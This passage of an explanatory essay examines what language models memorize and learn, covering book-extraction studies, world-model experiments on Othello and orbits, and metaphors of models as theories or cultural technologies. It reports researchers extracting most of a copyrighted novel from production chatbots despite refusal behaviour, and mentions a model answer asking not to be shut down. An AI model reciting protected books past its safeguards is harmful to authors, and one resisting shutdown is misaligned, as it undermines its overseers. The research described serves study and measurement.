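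A small preprint, *Specification Oracles* (Cull and McCarthy, 2026), examines this sharing more directly. It used generated imaginary worlds, each described by 596 facts about rooms, doors and factions. In some worlds the facts were independent, and in others they followed rules, such as every room in a region containing the same hazard. A 7-billion-weight model learned each world either by training a small set of extra weights or by writing itself notes of limited length. With the extra weights, accuracy averaged over different storage sizes was 18.5 percentage points higher for the worlds with rules, though the gain was smallest where several rules interacted. With notes the difference was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. The notes mostly listed facts one at a time, repeating the same hazard for each room. The experiment can't separate the effect of the storage from the effect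 of the training method, and the extra weights took up at least ten times as much space as the notes. Still, the result fits the idea that training tends to replace a list with a rule when there is a rule to find.

### Recovering books from models

Researchers usually test what a large model has memorized by giving it part of a known document and checking whether it continues with the exact words that follow.

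*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a match doesn't always mean the model memorized the passage. Any capable chatbot will repeat a sentence if the user asks it to, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation, and took success as proof of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method also got it to produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, which Llama 2 couldn't have memorized because he made it in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

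They propose running the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen. They tested the open model OLMo 2, whose training data are public, on ten-token pieces of Wikipedia (seven or eight words). It completed about 7.5 percent of the pieces from its training data, but it also completed unseen pieces about a quarter as often, so roughly 24 percent of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. Memorization is much easier to tell from predictability in longer passages. In a test of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on 50-token passages from books, good guessing couldn't explain any probability above a threshold, which was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. Many passages can therefore leave a detectable trace in the weights even though nobody would ever get the model to produce them by asking.

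The most detailed study of books is by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 percent. For comparison, a model that gave each correct token a 90 percent chance would produce all 50 about once in 200 attempts, or 0.5 percent of the time.

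As a control, they ran the test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Nothing passed except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. For one of the Books3 titles, it could complete only well-known passages that the book quotes, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

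Most of the models had memorized almost none of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most, could complete only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, however, passages that met the 0.1 percent standard covered about 96 percent of the text, and those the model would complete correctly at least half the time covered 43 percent. For Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was in the same collection, the share stayed below 0.4 percent in every model. Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a program to repeatedly extend the text with the model's most probable continuation. Apart from some chapter headings, which they supplied, the model reproduced the whole 304-page book almost perfectly.

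These rates are probably too low. The rate for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent when the researchers gave the model 800 tokens of context instead of 50. Exact matching also misses copies with a word or two changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) included those copies, and the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 would reproduce rose from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

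Companies that sell access to chatbots try to prevent them from reciting books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 to continue *Harry Potter* from its opening. Both did, and the researchers recovered 76.8 percent of the book from Gemini and 70.3 percent from Grok, counting only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. Most of their experiments with copyrighted books yielded 10 percent or less. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that a chatbot's refusal to recite a text doesn't show that the text is missing from its weights. Developers' claims that their models store no copies are therefore wrong for at least some books, whatever courts decide about the legal meaning of "copy".

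It isn't fully clear why a model memorizes one book and not another. Repetition seems to be a large part of the reason. The seven largest models in the 2025 study had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both containing famous lines that appear all over the internet. Popular books also tend to have many copies and excerpts online. But training choices matter too. Llama 3.1 70B could produce about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba could produce 4 and 6 percent.

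Chiang's JPEG comparison misrepresents how the loss is spread. JPEG removes detail across the whole photograph, so every part gets somewhat blurry. A language model can hold one novel almost to the letter and keep nothing recognizable of another's wording. This is worse for a user than an even blur, because a correct quotation from a famous book is no assurance that a quotation from an obscure one is correct. The photocopier is a better comparison, since it reproduced most of the floor plan faithfully and got a few numbers wrong. But it fits some made-up facts less well, because it lost numbers that it had scanned, whereas a model may produce a false birthday when the real one was never in its training data.

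### What it takes to predict text well

Memorized passages are a small part of what a large model can produce, so the parrot claim depends on the rest of its output, where the model puts together new sentences. Barak accepts that pretraining rewards something like parroting, but he objects that the score on that task is a poor guide to what a model can do. He compares two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, with 13 billion and 175 billion weights. By his calculation, the smaller one typically gave the correct next token a probability of 14 percent and the larger one 17.7 percent, which makes them nearly equal as parrots. But on three-digit subtraction problems, the smaller one got 9.2 percent right and the larger one 94.2 percent.

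Chiang noted in his essay that the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. He thought GPT-3 hadn't done this, because it made mistakes with larger numbers. That was fair evidence about GPT-3, but the calculator example weakens his own metaphor. If very good compression replaces examples with the rule behind them, calling a model a compressed copy doesn't establish whether it contains the examples or the rule. The GPT-3 researchers searched the training data for their three-digit test problems and found very few of them, so the larger model probably wasn't looking up answers, though it was still less reliable than a calculator.

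Barak also addresses Chiang's question about why people who still have the original would use a blurry copy. ChatGPT had about 100 million users by the time the essay appeared, so many people had found a use for it. That number shows only that the model is useful, and a compressed copy that answers questions could be useful too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, give a more general argument in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They imagine a model in training that reads a medical report. On the third day in hospital, the patient becomes confused and starts to tremble, and ammonia levels in the blood "were found to be". The doctor only had to copy the next word from a laboratory result, but the model has the harder task of predicting it from the preceding text. Suppose the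 model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent, and the next word is "normal". Its penalty is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "elevated", and training adjusts the weights to reduce that penalty. Over many reports, the model keeps its penalty low by getting better at telling which patients have high ammonia. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predicting text well requires learning about the world that the text describes.

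Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with older programs that choose each word by how often it followed the previous two or three. Such a program trained on Jane Austen produces phrases that sound like her, but its full sentences are incoherent. These programs fit the description of a stochastic parrot exactly, and they have existed for decades. If stitching phrases together were enough to discuss a diagnosis, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, somebody would have built a profitable business on it long before ChatGPT.

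Their argument shows that training rewards knowledge of medicine, but not that the model acquires it, because training equally rewards anything else that helps predict the word. Doctors may tend to mention ammonia only when the level is high, or may phrase the sentence differently when a result is normal. A model that picked up these habits would predict reports well but know little about patients. Critics of language models have found many such shortcuts, where a model passes a comprehension test by exploiting accidental patterns in the wording of the questions. A hospital could check for the ammonia shortcut by testing the model on patients whose levels doctors had measured routinely, so that the decision to mention the test gave no clue to the result. Another approach is to look for a model of the subject inside the network.

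Success on such a test wouldn't satisfy some critics either. In a 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to messages between two stranded people. It has never seen anything they talk about, but it learns which replies follow which messages, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the person on the other island reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. Bender and Koller argue that meaning connects words with things outside language, and that a learner who has only ever had the words can't work out the connection.

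The story combines a testable prediction with a definition. The prediction is that a system trained only on text will fail when something new comes up. Current chatbots could easily suggest how to turn sticks into a weapon, though they have seen far more text than two people could send each other, including plenty about bears. Under the definition, a system that has had no contact with bears doesn't know what "bear" means, so even excellent answers can't refute the claim. The definition applies less cleanly to models like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained on images, audio and video as well as text, although it is disputable whether a recording of a bear counts as contact with one.

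The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod takes a position between the two sides. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024), he denies that a model must be blind to what words mean because it was trained to predict them. Networks trained on word prediction turn out to represent words in a way that also works for translation, for telling the senses of "bank" apart and for many other tasks that depend on meaning. Grindrod doesn't think that language models have thoughts with a content of their own, but he argues that their words can still have meaning because they belong to a language that people already use. Somebody who has only overheard the name of a distant village can still ask about it, since other people have tied the name to the place. In the same way, a model's sentence about the boiling point of water is about water. On this view, a real parrot's squawk isn't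 about anything in that way, so the parrot metaphor is wrong about a model's output even if the skeptics are right that nothing inside the model understands it.

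## The model as a frozen theory: generalizations fixed at a date

When training replaces a list of examples with the rule behind them, the model resembles a theory more than a copy, because a theory also condenses many observations into something that covers unobserved cases. Calling the theory frozen adds that its rules stop changing when training ends, while the world keeps changing. "Frozen theory" isn't an established label like "stochastic parrot", but it combines the common claims that models contain generalizations and that these date from the end of training.

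Physicists also fit their models to data, as the physics blog post *Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, by 4gravitons, points out. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, leaves some numbers open, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, and physicists fix them by experiment. Training fixes a network's weights in much the same way, and both models then predict new observations. In *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, Habaraduwa (2024) reports and disputes the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi's stronger claim that learned weights are themselves scientific theories.

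The French philosopher Gaston Bachelard made a related comparison in the 1930s when he described scientific instruments as materialized theories. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands steadily as it warms. Its makers relied on that theory when they marked the scale, but a nurse can take a temperature without knowing it. Thermometer makers have their theory before they start, whereas philosophers disagree about whether the makers of a trained model need one.

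### Whether learning from data needs a theory

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, announced "the end of theory". He argued that with enough data, computers could find the correlations and scientists could stop making hypotheses. Few scientists would go that far, but milder versions of this view are common. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, quotes a 2019 report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute that describes the standard scientific use of machine learning as a search for hidden patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from".

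Andrews thinks nobody can learn from data this way. The argument goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who pointed out that no number of past sunrises guarantees another tomorrow. Anyone who generalizes has to assume something beyond the observations, and even treating several events as cases of the same thing requires a concept of that thing. Machine learning generalizes from examples, so it needs such assumptions too.

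The no-free-lunch theorems, a set of mathematical results from 1996, support a similar point. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules that assign a yes or a no to each of four inputs. Once a program has seen the answers for three inputs, two rules still fit, one with a yes for the fourth input and one with a no. If all 16 rules are equally likely, every program gets the fourth answer right half the time on average. A program can do better only if it favors some rules and the world tends to follow rules of that kind. Researchers call this preference the program's inductive bias.

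Andrews counts assumptions like these as theory, but Termine, Ratti and Facchini don't in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2024). In a later draft, Termine and colleagues reserve the word for the knowledge of the field that uses the model, such as the laws, background assumptions and vocabulary of cell biology. The assumption that similar inputs usually have similar outputs isn't part of biology, so it doesn't count. They argue that, on this definition, building a model mostly doesn't depend on theory, but using it does. An engineer could train a network on hospital records without knowing what a creatinine level is, but a doctor needs medical knowledge to decide how to respond to the network's warning.

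Wolfgang Pietsch had made a similar distinction in 2015. He said that scientists bring in theory when they frame a problem and choose which quantities are relevant, while the learning program has no built-in assumptions about how those quantities depend on each other.

Much of this dispute is about the word "theory", but the two sides also disagree about a practical question, whether people need to know a field to build a good model for it. AlphaFold supports Andrews. When one amino acid in a protein changes between species, another one far along the chain often changes with it, which suggests that the two touch in the folded protein. To use this clue, AlphaFold's designers gave the network sets of related sequences lined up for comparison, along with the known structures of similar proteins. A team that knew nothing about evolution probably wouldn't have thought of that. Language models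 fit Termine and colleagues' account better. Nobody has to write the rules of grammar into them, and they use a general-purpose design called the transformer, which researchers have also trained on board games and planetary orbits with few changes.

Termine and colleagues also complain that Andrews shifts between saying that machine learning always depends on theory and saying that it should, which seems pointless advice if it always does. The two claims are compatible if the advice is to admit the assumptions. Andrews worries that researchers who believe they have none will mistake an arbitrary modeling choice for a discovery. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Termine and colleagues move closer to Andrews by accepting that a finished model remains theory-laden in a weak sense.

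### Models as toy models

Theoretical assumptions can go into a model without making it a theory of anything. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine-learning models to the highly simplified "toy models" that scientists use to explore an idea.

Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbors are of the same kind, and the board ends up segregated even when each piece needs only some similar neighbors. No real city works like this, since moving on the board costs nothing and there is no institutional racism. The model still supports the true and careful claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even a weak preference about their neighbors' race.

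Sullivan finds similar simplifications throughout machine learning. The simplest neural networks treat their inputs as independent, even when those inputs are symptoms that cause one another. A well-known network for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, shrinks every photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and processes it as lists of red, green and blue values. Some critics doubt that the network represents melanoma, because its data are so unlike real skin. Sullivan replies that representation doesn't require similarity. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colors supports the same conclusions about his face as an ordinary one, as long as the viewer knows how to convert the colors back.

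This is convincing for the photographs, because anyone can look up how the software resized them. It is less helpful for the patterns inside the network, where the right translation may be unknown. Researchers have to use a second, simplified model to estimate which features of a mole affected the first model's output. Sullivan accepts that most models therefore show only how something could work. If the melanoma network relies on a certain difference in pigment, doctors need evidence from outside the network to find out whether that difference is a sign of cancer.

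The three accounts conflict over cases like the assumption that inputs are independent. Andrews would call it a theoretical assumption about the disease. Sullivan calls it an idealization, which can be false and still useful. Termine and colleagues could reply that it isn't about the disease, since engineers use the same design to predict weather and credit scores. None of these positions establishes what a network has learned by the end of training, which researchers have to test by experiment.

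### The board behind the moves

The best-known early experiment used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must turn over at least one of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained small programs, called probes, that could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the network's predictions changed accordingly. This was good evidence that the network had formed something like an internal board and used it to predict moves, rather than only repeating sequences from its training data.

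A probe can find information that the network doesn't rely on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether networks use the board as scientists use a theory, to draw conclusions about new problems from very little data.

Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network a little further on 100 labeled examples, and looked at how it labeled the rest. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position. A network that generalizes by position should give such games the same label and should often give different labels to games that end in different positions. The researchers scored the two abilities separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for answers that carry no information.

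A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. One that had never seen the game before training on the labels scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game therefore did not make the transformer rely more on positions, and it made the transformer more likely to treat different positions as the same. Four other network designs got better at treating identical positions alike after learning the game, but they also got worse at telling different ones apart.

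The networks were especially likely to treat two different positions as one when both allowed exactly the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to draw the board. It often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one, so it had recovered as much of the board as predicting the next move required.

These results don't refute Li and colleagues, who tested whether the network used a board for the task it was trained on. A network can track the discs well enough to play legally and still not use their positions as its starting point for a new task. That makes it a poorer theory than the probes suggested, because people expect a theory to help with problems it wasn't designed to solve.

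### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same force accounts for falling apples and tides. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, imagined a Newton who had machine learning but couldn't deduce the law himself. They guessed that inside the machine he would find a tangle of numerical relationships that might take hundreds of pages to print, rather than the inverse-square law.

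Vafa and colleagues ran a version of this experiment. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions from earlier ones. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. The network had seen only coordinates, so its success showed much more than a chatbot's would have, since a chatbot could have recited Newton's law from a textbook.

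They then trained the network further to give the force on each planet, using the correct values at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test they used 10,000 solar systems and a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found that the network's predictions best fit F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. For another it found F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five samples produced five different formulas. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time, so the task itself was feasible.

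The strange formulas suggest that the network had no single rule for force that it applied everywhere, although its orbits were nearly perfect. A program that searches for a formula will return one even if the numbers follow no law, so the network probably didn't contain five odd theories of gravity.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) attributes the failure on the solar-system test to the method of testing instead. The paper repeated the test with two methods. One trained the network further, as Vafa and colleagues had done, and the other left its weights alone and read its internal activity with a probe. For Jupiter, the further-trained network's estimates had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true values, so they tended to rise where the true values fell. The probe's correlation stayed above 0.85 on the planets where further training had failed in this way. Its results were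 weaker elsewhere, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus and estimates for Uranus that were off by about 70 percent on average. The paper concludes that the network did contain the right physics and that the extra training destroyed it.

This suspicion is reasonable, since further training is known to overwrite what a network has learned. But a probe also learns from the correct answers. The planets' positions are in the network's input, so the probe may be learning some of the physics itself. Vafa and colleagues' point about Othello also applies here, because the network doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read.

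Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. Each coordinate was entered as one of 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn during training that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501, and it never fully did. The best linear fit to its internal map had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared in that map as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

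Liu and colleagues therefore gave a network the coordinates as plain numbers. At first, small errors grew until the predicted planets crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the token version, but it did so as Kepler had, by fitting an ellipse to past positions. With 100 past positions available, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

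The last change was to let the network see only two positions at a time. Newton's theory needs no more than that, because two positions give the planet's velocity and the force gives the change in velocity. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull there produces an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept moving in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun pulls it inward by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is where a planet on that circle would be. A network with only two positions can't fit an ellipse to the past, so it has to calculate the next position in roughly this way. Its internal activity encoded the force with an R² of 0.999, while the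 R² for the ellipse dropped to about 0.9.

So the same kind of network can learn either theory, depending on how much of the past it sees. That weakens the claim that it can't learn Newtonian physics, but it also shows that good prediction alone doesn't produce Newtonian physics. The networks that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who cared only about prediction would therefore have chosen a network that had learned Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that had learned forces could handle situations unlike its training data.

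Their result also bears on the dispute over theory-free learning. They describe the assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past as simple and general, and it includes nothing about gravity. But they settled on two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. An earlier project, which Vafa and colleagues mention, recovered the law of gravitation from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. In both cases, people who already knew much of the theory supplied enough of it for the network to find the rest.

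Orbits are a very simple test, and language models train on far richer data, so the results don't carry over directly. But *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found a similar problem in larger systems, in networks that learn from experience how an environment changes. It concluded that current training methods still don't lead these networks to the environment's true dynamics.

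### What can change after training

The word "frozen" is only partly right in suggesting that a model can't take in anything new. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro on 1 January 2026. A model whose training data end in 2024 was trained on a huge number of Bulgarian prices in leva and no documents from after the change, but there are several ways to bring it up to date.

With retrieval, a search tool adds a recent page about the euro to the prompt. The weights stay the same, and a new conversation starts without the page. The model can now answer that Bulgarians pay in euros. It can also convert the old price of a coffee, 3 leva, to about 1.53 euros at the official rate of 1.95583 leva to the euro, because it has already learned how exchange rates work. This is like applying an old theory to a new observation, and it works as long as the theory still holds. Retrieval would not have helped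 the climate network that failed when the sea became warmer, because the network already had the new temperature in its input and the rule it had learned was wrong.

When the page contradicts what the model learned in training, the model may stick to the lev because so many documents mentioned it. Or it may trust pages too readily and accept even a hoax that says Bulgaria has adopted the dollar. A model that always followed the page would pass a test made up only of true updates, so a fair test has to include false ones. It should also include questions about the consequences of an update. A model may correctly name the euro and, two questions later, advise a tourist to change money into leva. In Austin's sense of knowledge, which requires getting the relevant consequences right, that model doesn't yet know that the currency has changed.

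A user can also teach a model by example. If the prompt lists ten prices in leva with their equivalents in euros, the model may convert an eleventh correctly, although nobody has stated the rate. Again the weights don't change, but this time the model has picked up a rule as well as a fact. The frozen-theory metaphor doesn't explain this well, because showing examples to a theory doesn't turn it into a theory of something else. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model, a large model that people adapt to many tasks, as a learning procedure that takes in examples and produces a way of predicting new cases. Their definition covers both a network that someone trains further and a language model that gets the examples in its prompt. On this view, the weights determine how the model learns from a prompt, including which rules it tends to favor, but not what it will conclude.

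Some systems write notes to a file and add them to later prompts. The information then outlasts the conversation, but it reaches the model through the prompt, as a retrieved page does, and the weights don't change. Cull and McCarthy's experiment with imaginary worlds suggests that notes work better for individual facts than for general rules.

Continued training is the only one of these methods that changes the weights. It can change answers to questions that no new document mentions, so after enough text about the euro, the model might stop quoting Bulgarian rents in leva, even without a reminder. These broad effects also make it risky. If *The Observer Effect in World Models* is right, a small amount of training on forces was enough to ruin what the orbit network had learned about them.

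Developers mostly train models at intervals and release each new version with a later cutoff, much as a publisher brings out new editions of a textbook. "Frozen" describes each version's weights well, but it fits a chatbot less well because the chatbot also uses whatever pages, examples and notes are in the prompt.

### Claims that nobody has written down

A trained model is least like a theory in how people find out that it is wrong. Under Newton's law of gravitation, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. Anyone can measure the force and, if the result differs, identify the claim that failed. The philosopher Karl Popper made this openness to refutation the mark of a scientific theory. A model's weights are a list of numbers with no explicit claim about force or distance, and reading them doesn't reveal which observation would count against them.

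Habaraduwa adds a criterion from the physicist David Deutsch, who says that a good explanation is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained the seasons by the goddess Demeter and a marriage contract that bound her daughter to Hades. Any other god or contract would have worked as well, so the story could be changed to fit almost any evidence. Neural networks are very easy to vary in this sense, because training can adjust millions or billions of weights to fit whatever data come next.

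Hooker and Hooker object that demanding falsifiable claims of machine learning begs the question, because it assumes that science has to work through models people can interpret. They describe machine learning as "not so much unfalsifiable as self-correcting". This is fair as far as predictions go. If a network predicts the wrong position for Mars, the prediction is false, and more training may correct the error.

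The correction doesn't explain the error. In the 19th century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They didn't give up the theory, so refutation is less simple in practice than Popper's rule suggests. Because Newton's law states how every mass pulls on every other, they could calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but the search for a planet to explain it failed. The fault was in Newton's law, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the deviation. If a network had mispredicted both orbits, its errors would not have indicated that Uranus's deviation came from an unknown planet and Mercury's from a fault in the theory.

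Researchers can try to supply the missing statement themselves, as Vafa and colleagues did by fitting formulas to the network's forces. A measurement can refute such a formula, but the formula is the researchers' summary of what the network does, and a different sample of solar systems led to a different formula. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of probes. They found the force in their network because they knew to look for it, and a probe for force would not have revealed a law that no physicist had yet thought of.

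## The model as a proxy for human knowledge: libraries, markets and stand-ins for people

The frozen-theory metaphor is about what a model has learned about the world, such as where planets go or what a coffee costs in Bulgaria. But a language model learned most of this from text that people wrote, so one could also say that the knowledge belongs to those people and the model passes it on. On this view the model is a proxy for many people the user will never meet, as a library or a market price is.

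The best-known case for this view is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They think the usual debate about whether large models are intelligent agents is misconceived, and argue that the models combine features of cultural and social technologies. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print, libraries and internet search, let people use what others have learned. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, coordinate people who know little about one another. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

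Farrell and colleagues' claim that AI models are a cultural technology is about what models are, not how much they will change society. Steam engines transformed culture without being a cultural technology, and a cultural technology such as Wikipedia may have limited effects. The size of AI's social effects would therefore neither prove nor refute the claim. It matters more whether comparing models with libraries and markets helps to predict what models do well and badly.

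### What a price leaves out

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in 1945 how a price lets people act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a canning factory on another continent uses less tin even though its managers never hear about the mine.

Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy, which they define as incomplete, selective and irreversible. For example, two towns can have the same average income of $50,000 when everybody in one earns that amount and, in the other, half the people earn $10,000 and half earn $90,000. Nobody can tell from the average which town is which. A price can also leave out something important, such as the damage done by carbon emissions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to housing, where trouble was building.

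On this account, a large model summarizes text and pictures much as prices summarize an economy. Farrell and colleagues borrow Chiang's comparison to a JPEG to describe the loss of detail, but add that a model can also rework the material it summarizes, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language.

Farrell and Shalizi developed the comparison in a 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use the term coarse-graining for a simplified representation of something complex that is meant to keep its main features. One example is the rough ranking among macaques. A monkey that expects to lose a fight signals submission, and these signals add up to the ranking, so no monkey has to remember every fight. A census is another example. A language model is a coarse-graining of its training text that developers have adjusted to be more useful in conversation.

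The 2026 paper puts more weight than the earlier one on who gains and loses from a summary. In 19th-century Chicago, grain traders introduced standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could then mix good grain with poor grain until the blend just qualified for a better grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi predict that people who lose out from AI systems will find it even harder, because neural networks are already known to use obscure internal categories, some of which may match no human concept.

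People also respond to being summarized. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials have manipulated the growth figures. Farrell and Shalizi predict that officials whose superiors rely on a language model's reports will write documents to make those reports favorable to them. So a proxy can mislead even if it summarizes its sources faithfully, because people may have written those sources to influence it.

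### A catalog with no gaps

*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) compares language models to card catalogs, the drawers of index cards that once listed a library's books. Shalizi thinks a model, like a catalog, puts its reader in touch with the works of other minds. To him, worrying that models will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a card catalog going feral.

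He bases this on the statistics of predicting text. Most prompts are new, so the model has to treat them as similar to contexts it has seen, which statisticians call smoothing. Suppose nobody has ever written a letter applying to be a lighthouse keeper. In a very simplified version of smoothing, a model might treat the request as 70 percent like a letter to the coastguard and 30 percent like a letter to a museum. If 90 percent of coastguard letters and 60 percent of museum letters end with "Yours faithfully", it gives that ending a probability of

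0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81.

The user gets a sensible letter that isn't in any document. The model also leaves out whatever makes lighthouses different from both, which is one reason Shalizi calls these models lossy.

The catalog comparison also fails because of smoothing. If a library doesn't have a book, there is no card for it, and the reader knows to look elsewhere. A model produces plausible text whether or not it has learned the fact, as it did with the invented birthdays. A card also gives an author, a title and a shelf number, so the reader can find the book and judge it, while an answer from the weights alone has none of these. The comparison works much better for a chatbot that retrieves pages and links to them.

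Shalizi avoids this problem with another comparison, which draws on the historian Jacques Barzun. Barzun distinguished intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, from intellect, the intelligence a community has stored in shared forms. Inventing the alphabet took great intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks models have absorbed nearly all the formulas, templates and stereotypes that people write with. He says they offer this stored intellect but not creative intelligence.

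### Tracing an answer back to its authors

If a model connects its users with authors, it should be possible to find out which authors. Shalizi, writing alone and with Farrell, says that people with access to the model and its training data can do this with influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training.

The direct method would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare. That is far too expensive to do for each document, so researchers use calculus to estimate the result:

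influence of document *d* on answer *a* ≈ ∇log p(*a*) · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(*d*)

The first term is the direction that would move the weights to make the answer more probable, and the last term is the direction that would make the document more probable. H measures how firmly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place. If the two directions largely agree, the document made the answer more likely.

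Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight, which it sets to the average of four temperature readings. If the readings are 88, 90, 92 and 94, the weight is 91. Without the last reading it would be 90, so that reading raised the weight by 1. The influence method estimates this effect without recalculating the average, as (94 − 91)/4 = 0.75, which is in the right direction and roughly the right size. Large neural networks require further approximations, because H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights.

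In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, they looked for the documents that most influenced an answer in which an AI system asked not to be shut down. The top passages for a smaller model mostly shared some words with the answer, while those for the largest model shared its theme, such as a machine's wish to survive. The influence on a typical answer was spread over many documents, so the model wasn't just reciting a few of them. But a document had almost no influence if two key phrases appeared in it in the opposite order.

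These results support part of the claim, since answers do depend on what particular people wrote. In larger models, they depend on the subject of that writing as well as its wording. But influence is a weaker relationship than contact. An author who quotes a myth to refute it may make the model more likely to repeat the myth, and would hardly consider the user who hears it a reader. The user can't see the authors or ask what they meant. A chatbot's user is in touch with authors much as the canning factory is in touch with the tin miners. Farrell and Shalizi accept something close to this, saying that machinery mediates the relationship, which gives users the illusion of dealing only with a machine.

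### Imitation and innovation

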